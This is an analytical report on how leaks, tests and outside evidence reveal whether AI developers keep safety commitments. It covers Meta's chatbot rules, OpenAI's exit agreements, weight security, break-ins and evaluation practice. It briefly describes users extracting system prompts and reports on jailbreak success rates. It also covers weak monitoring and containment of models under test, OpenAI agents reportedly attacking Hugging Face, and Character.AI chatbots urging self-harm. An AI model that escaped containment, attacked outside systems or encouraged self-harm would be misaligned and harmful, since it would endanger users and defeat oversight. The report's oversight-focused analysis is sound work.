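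A developer could show each group of graders only the rules for its own task. That would limit what any one person could leak, but graders who see only part of a policy are more likely to apply it inconsistently. Good training needs clear instructions with plenty of examples, which are also the most useful material for a reporter.

Contractors' instructions can mislead readers who do not know their purpose. If a supplier tells workers to write racist insults, the developer might be teaching a chatbot to produce them or collecting examples for a filter that blocks them. Instructions may also cover a single experiment that never reached the public product. Company-wide standards with a list of approvers, like Meta's, are much stronger evidence of what a developer permits. Reuters did not say in its report how it obtained Meta's standards, so we cannot assume they came from a contractor.

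### Rules recovered from the chatbot itself

Some rules can become public without an insider's help. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a user's conversation with a chatbot. The model processes this text along with the user's messages, and users can sometimes get it to repeat the instructions. Publishing the recovered text is a leak if the developer kept the prompt private, but nobody has to risk a job to get it. Anyone with an account, possibly millions of people, can try.

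Recovered text needs checking because a model can invent plausible instructions. The text is more likely to be real if many separate conversations produce the same wording, and confirmation from the developer is stronger evidence. Developers may also train a model on a longer document that describes the character and values they want it to have. The model can sometimes reproduce parts of that document, but the result is less reliable than a recovered prompt because the document is not in the text the model is processing.

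Developers can avoid the question of authenticity by publishing their prompts. SpaceX Super Intelligence, Elon Musk's AI company formerly called xAI, published prompt material for its chatbot Grok. Virginia quoted it in a lawsuit on 23 November 2026, according to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses*. The state says the material told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

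Virginia compares those instructions with what users could make. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, and by January there was a global backlash over fake sexualised images of real people, some of whom appeared to be children. The company says that "bad actors" misused the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. Nobody needs to establish whether the prompt is genuine, but the two sides can still dispute how much it contributed, because training and any filters that check requests and results also affect what a product generates.

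### Comparing the rules with the product

Outsiders who learn a chatbot's content rules can test whether it follows them by asking it questions. They can't check most other commitments this way. Meta has not released its revised standards, but researchers can still test how its assistant responds to an account registered to a teenager. They have no similar way to find out who can copy Meta's model weights.

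Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, wrote that documents like the leaked standards are among the best guides to how chatbots can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta kept them confidential but wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. Published standards would be especially useful to testers, who would know which borderline cases to try and what the developer considered a correct answer.

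Testing can prove that a chatbot sometimes breaks a rule, but it can't easily prove that breaches are rare. If the true rate of breaches is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent test conversations is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n. So testers who find no breach in 300 conversations can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A chatbot that has a million comparable conversations a day could still break the rule up to 10,000 times daily. Real children may also write differently from adult testers, and the developer can change the model the day after a test.

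Individual transcripts reveal even less about how common a behaviour is. On 7 October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general filed an unredacted version of a lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. In the transcripts the state cites, chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* says it is unclear how the conversations came about. If the transcripts are genuine, they show that the chatbots could respond this way, but not whether the company's rules allowed it. The filing also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre about a chatbot that had urged suicide. The email is better evidence of what Character.AI knew than of how often its chatbots did this.

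A leaked rule and a test are most useful together. If the rule forbids something that the chatbot regularly does, the developer has failed to enforce its policy. If the rule allows it, the developer has authorised the behaviour, so better enforcement would not help. In Meta's case, Stone's statement pointed to poor enforcement, but the leaked standards showed that the guidance itself was part of the problem.

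### The distance from severe risks

Safety frameworks mainly address dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Few of their promises depend on whether a chatbot may flirt, insult a group of people or draw a celebrity. Content rules are relevant to a framework when a developer counts a chatbot's refusal to help with weapons as a safeguard. A leaked rule that allowed such help would be serious evidence of a broken commitment, and testers could check whether the product follows it.

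The passages Reuters described from Meta's standards covered children, race, false information, and images of violence or famous people, not that kind of help. Other teams usually handle model security and testing for dangerous capabilities, so Meta's failure over its chatbot rules is only weak evidence about how well those teams work.

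## Employment terms, contracts and resource pledges

Employment terms affect whether people who know how a company tests and secures its models can talk about it, though the terms themselves reveal little about those practices. The best-known leak of such terms came from OpenAI. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned as joint leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Several other safety staff had already left, and hardly any of them would explain why. On 17 May the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the papers that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign.

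### The exit agreements at OpenAI

The papers included a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI, and a non-disclosure clause, which barred them from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said he gave up what would probably have been a huge sum by leaving without signing.

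OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. On 18 May Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and apologised. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later Vox published some of the documents, drawn from hundreds of leaked pages:

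- A separation letter gave leavers 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it with Diane Yoon, then head of personnel.
- The secret non-disparagement agreement offered nothing in return except equity the employee already owned. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed it.
- The incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity repeated the 60-day condition. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could sell. The signature page, dated 10 April 2023, had three signatures, all of them Altman's.

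The leaked emails showed how OpenAI used these terms. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the company gave people seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that refusing could affect their equity and added, "That's true for everyone." Another former employee consulted a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets people turn their equity into cash. He would have kept his equity on paper, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's.

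OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from the clause, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. It was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

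### Why the signed papers were strong evidence

In his apology, Altman said he had not known about the equity terms, a specific claim that documents could test. His signature was on papers that included those terms, and OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether there was a contradiction. If he had said only that OpenAI valued openness, the papers would have embarrassed the company without contradicting him.

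Still, a signature does not prove that someone read the text. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms, but the documents cannot establish that. Four executives had signed one part or another, however, so the terms had not escaped senior management altogether. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. By his account, people at OpenAI knew about the problem before Piper's article and had not yet fixed it.

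The leak included the contract terms, signatures approving them, and emails showing staff enforcing them in several cases. Few leaks show a rule, its approval and its enforcement together. The terms conflicted with OpenAI's general assurances about openness and outside oversight, but the company does not seem to have specifically promised beforehand that it would never use such clauses.

Exit papers are also among the easiest documents to leak and verify, since everyone who leaves receives a set. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Yet the equity provision stayed out of the press for about five years, apparently because the threat kept most of the people who held the evidence quiet.

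Confirming that OpenAI had released everyone was harder. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that anyone the company had not contacted might still be unable to say so. One former employee wrote that OpenAI had released them from the non-disparagement clause but apparently not from the duty to hide the agreement. They did not mention the agreement until the company gave them permission.

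*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found that only five of a possible 500 people had publicly said OpenAI had released them from non-disparagement agreements, so the silence of the others meant very little. It asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, because each announcement would make the remaining silence more informative.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. The company said in 2024 that it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and that it had been removing them since 1 June. It said it had never tied them to vested equity. It also said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose that they had, and that it regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this.

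The only agreement whose wording became public was clear. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed it when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. In it, both sides promised to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. As at OpenAI, the signed text contradicted what the company had said about it, though other people's agreements may have been vaguer.

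In other respects Nanda's terms were much milder. Anthropic offered him new money instead of threatening what he had already earned, and it paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The clause also preserved his right to make protected disclosures under British employment law and to report crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities. Anthropic released him from both clauses when he asked, so his post was closer to an authorised disclosure than a leak. He had little to reveal. He described himself as broadly a fan of the company, although he worried that it was too willing to push AI capabilities forward.

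Nanda's clause was mutual, and OpenAI excluded mutual clauses from its general release. So a former OpenAI employee with a similar agreement would have remained bound by it unless the company made a separate exception.

Anthropic's safety framework now rules out secret non-disparagement clauses, so the company would breach it by putting the same secrecy clause in a new contract. A single leaked severance agreement could prove the breach, and very few other promises in any framework could be proven broken by one document.

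### From the leak to published policies

The "right to warn" open letter, which asked for whistleblower protection, followed on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) describes it as a response to the exit agreements and to weak oversight of the industry. The signatories wanted companies to exempt staff from confidentiality terms so they could warn regulators and the public about risks.

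In July it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. This was narrower than the public complaint in May, when most of the anger was about stopping people from criticising OpenAI in public.

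Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for copies of any revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked for details of every request employees had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. The answers would have shown the new rules and something of how the company handled such requests. The leak could show neither because it had exposed only the old contract and a handful of emails.

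OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, so for at least three weeks it was inviting staff to raise concerns while threatening, in its exit papers, those who criticised it after leaving. The company later published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation. According to OpenAI's website, the policy also confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general.

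Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy for giving few details about how it would protect people. Complaints also went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded the policy, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a campaign group, called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also records that the group had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so AIWI was partly judging how well OpenAI had followed AIWI's advice. There were also few policies to compare it with. When AIWI reviewed Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its framework, four of the six major AI companies AIWI was tracking published no whistleblowing policy.

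The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the 2024 exit terms. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. A company can withdraw its own policy much more easily than it can change a law, so the lobbying is a reason not to give the improved policies too much weight.

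Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and they probably restrict safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clauses did. One former OpenAI employee argued this in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Confidentiality agreements already forbid any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information. OpenAI's stated grounds for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026 fit this argument, since they concerned the handling of sensitive information rather than disparagement.

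### Contracts between companies

Employees hold copies of their exit papers, but a commercial contract is also held by another organisation with its own interests. Either side might leak a term to gain an advantage in a renegotiation, or to get its version of a dispute into the press first. If 30 people at each of two companies hold a contract, and each has the invented 0.05% yearly chance of leaking used earlier, the chance of a leak is about 3% a year. If a dispute then raises the chance to 2% for each of the 30 people at one company, the chance of a leak that year rises to at least 45%.

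While both sides benefit from a deal, neither has much reason to embarrass the other. Microsoft, for instance, was an investor in OpenAI and its supplier when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, credits Microsoft and OpenAI's workforce with getting him reinstated. A partner with that much at stake would probably raise a worry about safety terms privately. Contract leaks are therefore likely to come mostly from failing partnerships, and contracts between satisfied partners may stay secret however weak their safety terms are.

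The leaker's motive also affects what the public sees, because one party to a contract can pass on the clause that helps it and leave out a definition or later amendment that changes the meaning. Reporters can ask the other party for the missing pages, which it may well supply to defend itself. They rarely have that check for an internal document, because the only other holder is the company that the leak embarrasses.

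A contract is good evidence of what two parties agreed, but much weaker evidence of what they did afterwards. If a leaked Anthropic contract let a customer switch off a safeguard that the company's safety policy requires, it would show that the promised review of major contracts had failed or never taken place, but not whether the customer ever switched the safeguard off. News about commercial deals tends to cover who is buying what, as when The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a chip. Such a story can be accurate without revealing anything about the safety terms.

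### The superalignment team's share of computing power

OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of its computing power. The figure made the pledge easier to check, but a percentage is unclear unless the company specifies the total it refers to. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 400 units three years later, 20% of the original amount is only 5% of the later total. If the promise covers an average over several years, the company can also give the team very little at first and say the rest will come later.

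The public evidence that OpenAI fell short came mainly from people who had worked there. According to Gizmodo, Leike said that other parts of the company had been siphoning away his team's resources for months. He was well placed to know what his researchers had asked for and received. However, a change in the team's resources doesn't show whether it had the promised 20%. Settling that would require monthly figures for the team and the whole company, and agreement on what the promise meant.

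Leike had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities, and he wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The dispute is some reason to treat his claim with caution, but he also staked his reputation on it. He spoke out on 17 May, several days before OpenAI released anyone from its exit terms.

OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, which made the pledge even harder to assess. OpenAI could no longer keep the pledge if it had promised the computing power to that particular team. But if the promise was to the research, the company could say that other groups were continuing the work and using the computing power.

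The case is only limited evidence that leaks expose broken resource pledges. A named former employee raised the alarm by describing the company's practice, not by releasing a budget or allocation record. Resource pledges may belong with testing and security commitments, where the evidence needed to tell whether a company kept its word is scattered across internal systems.

### What speech terms do to other commitments

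OpenAI's exit agreements could reduce the chance that anyone would hear about a breach of its Preparedness Framework, though they contained no information about whether the company was following it. Suppose 20 current employees know that a company skipped a required test, and each has a 0.05% chance of revealing it in a year. Ten former employees also know, and with no job to lose, each has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of the 30 speaks is about 10%. If exit terms cut each former employee's chance to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2%, even though the company's conduct has not changed.

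The effect of OpenAI's terms is uncertain. The former employee who stressed confidentiality said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They were probably influenced by wanting a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They had since received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But an unenforceable clause can still silence people who never consult a lawyer, and OpenAI had given some former employees only a week to find one.

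The terms also applied to people whose job was to check AI developers. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, reported that OpenAI had only recently released her from them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former OpenAI staff in senior posts at the American and British government AI safety institutes and asked any who were free of the terms to say so. One commenter objected that such officials have their own reasons not to attack a company publicly and would be unlikely to feel constrained in their official duties. The objection has some merit, but the public still had an interest in knowing who had signed, and the agreement forbade signatories to disclose that they had.

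More criticism appeared after the release. Gizmodo described former employees as speaking out in large numbers and cited Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who called for better accountability and policy enforcement at OpenAI. But *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists Krueger among those the agreement never covered, so her criticism is not evidence of the release's effect. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported employees' claims that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests for a new model. The release may have made some of those sources feel freer to talk, but the resignations and publicity in May could have done so too.

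The discussion under that post also included a proposal for checking safety frameworks more directly. A developer would mark specific public statements, such as a promise to pause at a certain capability level until safeguards were ready. Employees could then dispute a statement without handing over documents, by attaching anonymous caveats or contradictions that the public would see beside it. This would work best for promises that hundreds of people can judge, since anonymity offers little protection in a team of five.

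## Model-weight security

A thief who copies a model's weights gets most of the benefit of training it at very little of the cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

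RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. It covers 38 ways to get at the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker described level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that a nation state has made its priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the world's most capable attackers.

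Some commitments, such as the 2023 White House pledge, mostly list security measures, while others describe the attackers that the measures should stop. Anthropic's framework defines its security standard partly by the attackers it covers, and in May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from that group. The standard is therefore probably narrower than RAND's third level, and Anthropic could fully keep its promise without reaching that level.

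A leak could prove that a company had broken a promise about who can access its model weights. If the company says that only people who need the weights can copy them, an authentic access list that included anyone else would contradict the claim. A promise to withstand criminals is about how an attack would turn out, which no document can record if nobody has tried one.

### Why a leak cannot confirm a security level

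Suppose a security level requires a developer to block all 38 kinds of attack, and the defence against each works on 99% of days, independently of the others. All 38 defences would then be working on only about 68% of days. A leaked document proving that one defence was working on a particular day would raise the chance that all of them were to just 69%, while proof that one had failed would lower it to zero.

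In practice, defences overlap, so one failure may not expose the weights, though several defences can fail for the same reason. But a leak can do much more to disprove a security claim than to support it.

The systems that protect model weights keep changing as staff move between teams and engineers replace software. A leaked security plan shows what a company intended to do, and an incident report shows what went wrong on one occasion. The most informative document would probably be a dated report by outside testers who had tried to reach the weights, though it would cover only the routes they tried and the systems as they were at the time.

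A successful theft could also stay secret, because a spy agency that stole a copy of a model would want to hide the theft and the developer might never notice. Once a leaked model is online, anyone can see that its protection has failed. RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model had permanently leaked, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

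RAND accepts that developers have security information they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Employees who fear helping a thief may keep such details from reporters, and a responsible editor would probably not print them. Employees and editors have much less reason to withhold the fact that executives ignored staff complaints. Press stories will therefore tend to cover a company's attitude to security, even if the sources know a lot about its systems.

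Ideas are also much easier to leak than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND notes that most uses don't require anyone to read them in full. The techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An outsider can pick up some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). An employee could therefore give away a model's design without having had access to its weights.

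### What companies publish about weight security

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept the 2023 pledge. They turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team excluded leaks and press reports, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

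Companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17% compared with 53% across all eight commitments. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of these, Amazon and Google also scored above zero, and the other 11 companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores. If Amazon and Google met one indicator each, the total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

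A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to earn a point, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to secure their weights but not to publish how they did so, and some of the 16 largely do not develop models. The researchers acknowledge that complete openness about these measures could undermine them. But for each indicator, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the researchers think the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

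High scores need the same caution. OpenAI came first overall with 83.3%, yet most of the leaked complaints about security in 2026 concern OpenAI. It earned its two points on weight security by describing a secure research environment and a system for controlling access, but a published description can't show how well either works.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

By April 2023 an intruder had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed confidential work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the intruder took details of the company's AI designs from forum posts but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The theft therefore did not include the model weights.

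Executives told the board and, at a meeting that month, the whole company. They did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell law enforcement because they did not believe a foreign government was involved. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting. Its anonymous sources described an event that every employee could have known about, so a lapse known only to a few engineers might never have come out.

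The intrusion added to a wider argument inside the company. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following year, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. People familiar with the memo described a fear that China could infiltrate OpenAI but, despite the title, did not say that it had. OpenAI told The New York Times in 2024 that it disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of its security.

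### Accidental exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in one week in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that outsiders could retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog. They included draft material about an unreleased model and details of a private event for chief executives. Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private.

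Anthropic fixed the problem after Fortune pointed it out. The company blamed human error and said the drafts did not involve its "core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture".

Five days later, Anthropic was found to have released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). It had apparently uploaded the original code to a public software platform along with the finished program. The release did not include the Claude model's weights, but Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought the code could help sophisticated attackers understand how Anthropic's models work and how the company deploys them.

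Paz also said Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks that large companies usually make before a release. Anthropic called the incident a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach", and denied that anyone had bypassed its normal safeguards. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

Both exposures in March involved company data other than model weights. A company that is careless with its website can still protect its weights strictly, and the people who publish blog posts don't normally need access to the weights. The incidents are a reason to ask whether one mistake could also expose the weights, but they don't show whether it could.

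### Break-ins and an alleged insider

Outsiders got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's systems in under 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started with a malicious image on a public developer forum and reached the company's internal code repository, spending less than $3,000 on AI services.

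In October, a start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff had tried for a few days without success before its AI agents got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code or model weights.

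Both companies have an interest in how people see the Cathedral break-in. Cathedral sells security services, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and failing to disclose all its activity. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought they were significant and that Anthropic could have done much better.

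Infobae argues that each AI developer is really two companies, one that guards its models like a vault and one that manages staff and sales with the same software as any other business. The distinction is useful, but the evidence doesn't support Infobae's further claim that the models' defenses repelled the attacks, because there is no sign that Hacktron or Cathedral tried to take any weights. Both reported their findings to the developer they had entered, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Someone planning a theft could have stayed in the system and looked for an employee with access to the weights.

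Insiders are another threat. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The unproven charge concerns the company's conversations, not its weights. In January a jury had convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. That case also involved company data other than weights.

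Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence that OpenAI ran a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI may have had such a programme without describing it publicly, and the company says it found the recorder itself, so their finding does not establish that the recorder was connected to a gap in detection.

### Warnings from OpenAI's employees

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 29 September 2026) describes the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

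The emails were mainly about containment, which means keeping a model inside its developer's test environment. Weight security means keeping people from copying the model. The two can overlap because a model that gets out might copy its own weights elsewhere. But the Times did not report that the employees had warned of stolen weights.

The exchange is good evidence of a decision, since reporters saw the messages and OpenAI did not dispute them in its published response. The evidence of OpenAI's usual practice is weaker. The employees said staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, including a lack of monitoring, and had asked about vulnerabilities in software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said the company brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly. Someone would need to see how OpenAI handled other warnings to know whether these cases were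 typical.

According to the full article, which DT Next republished, the outside researchers at Hacktron said their break-in could have given them full access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed a user's entire chat history if an attacker had already compromised the device. The report sat in OpenAI's official bug bounty programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded, OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the foundation received $500. Unlike Hacktron's case, which involved internal code and messages, this one involved customers' data.

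The article presents these examples as a pattern of OpenAI failing to prioritise security. That is a fair reading of the company's culture if the employees are right, but none of the examples shows that the models themselves were open to theft, which a reader could easily conclude. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

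More complaints came out in November, when five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some had taken them to senior leaders and the board, and came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

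OpenAI replied that the repository did not contain its model weights or all of its code, and that the company kept much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. One of the sources agreed that OpenAI had since restricted access to sensitive work. The White House pledge to limit access to those who need it covers model weights, so even if the five people are right about the code, their account doesn't show that OpenAI broke the pledge.

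Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems, so a tool that passed a review could become unsafe soon afterwards. This complaint concerns containment as well as attacks from outside. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

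OpenAI had already begun putting more effort into security. In August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. In early November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences, barely a week after news that the start-up had broken into Anthropic. It also raised the maximum reward for exceptional discoveries to $172,000, according to the announcement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. That is more than 26 times what it paid Hacktron.

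### How far the leaks reach

Leaks have exposed some security failures, so the claim that they rarely do is now too broad. Employees have revealed an intrusion that OpenAI kept from the public, an exchange in which executives put speed first, and years of complaints about access to code. But much of the other evidence came from accidents, outside researchers and criminal cases, so counting every security story as a leak would overstate how much insiders disclose.

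The cases better support the narrower claim about weights. None of them produced a list of people who could copy a model, or the results of an attempt to steal one. Outsiders could inspect the exposed Claude Code files and see that they contained no weights. Other reassurances are harder to check because the public has to rely on the company whose security is in question. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach its weights, and OpenAI said that its shared repository did not contain any. Both statements may well be true.

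Specialists have much the same difficulty. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to increasingly confine the weights to data centres. After explaining RAND's levels, she could give only her own estimate, because the information was "of course not publicly stated anywhere".

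## Evaluation results and testing practice

Developers publish much more about how they test their models than about how they protect the weights. Most of the information about testing appears in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But developers choose what goes into these cards, so a leak can still reveal a bad result they left out or show that they never ran a test.

A complete evaluation commitment states which tests a developer will run and when, what results will trigger safeguards or stop a release, and who decides. In 2024, OpenAI rated each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could not develop it further if it still rated critical. The company's Safety Advisory Group received a summary of the scores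 and advised its leaders if the group thought changes were necessary.

Promises about timing are usually looser, like the Seoul pledge to assess risks during training "as appropriate". Anthropic's six-month interval was unusually exact.

### Why raw results rarely leak

Few people see most test results, and some results are too dangerous to publish. Staff who don't see the results may not know which tests the company promised. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its word.

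Scores are also easy to misread if the reader doesn't know how they were measured. Suppose a model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that the model refuses all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A tester could truthfully report either figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of measure, and OpenAI runs these tests without the additional safeguards that protect the public product. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would probably think the product was much easier to misuse than it is.

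Leaked scores can also be authentic but wrong. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. If an employee had leaked the original scores before the launch, the leak would have contained the same error.

Developers sometimes announce worrying results themselves. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The public learns the conclusion and its consequences from such an announcement, but the company can still withhold the underlying data.

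Test schedules leak more easily than test results. Everyone who works on a rushed round of tests knows the deadline, including people who never see the final scores. They can tell a reporter about it without helping anyone build a weapon, and readers need no technical training to understand it.

### The rush to test GPT-4o

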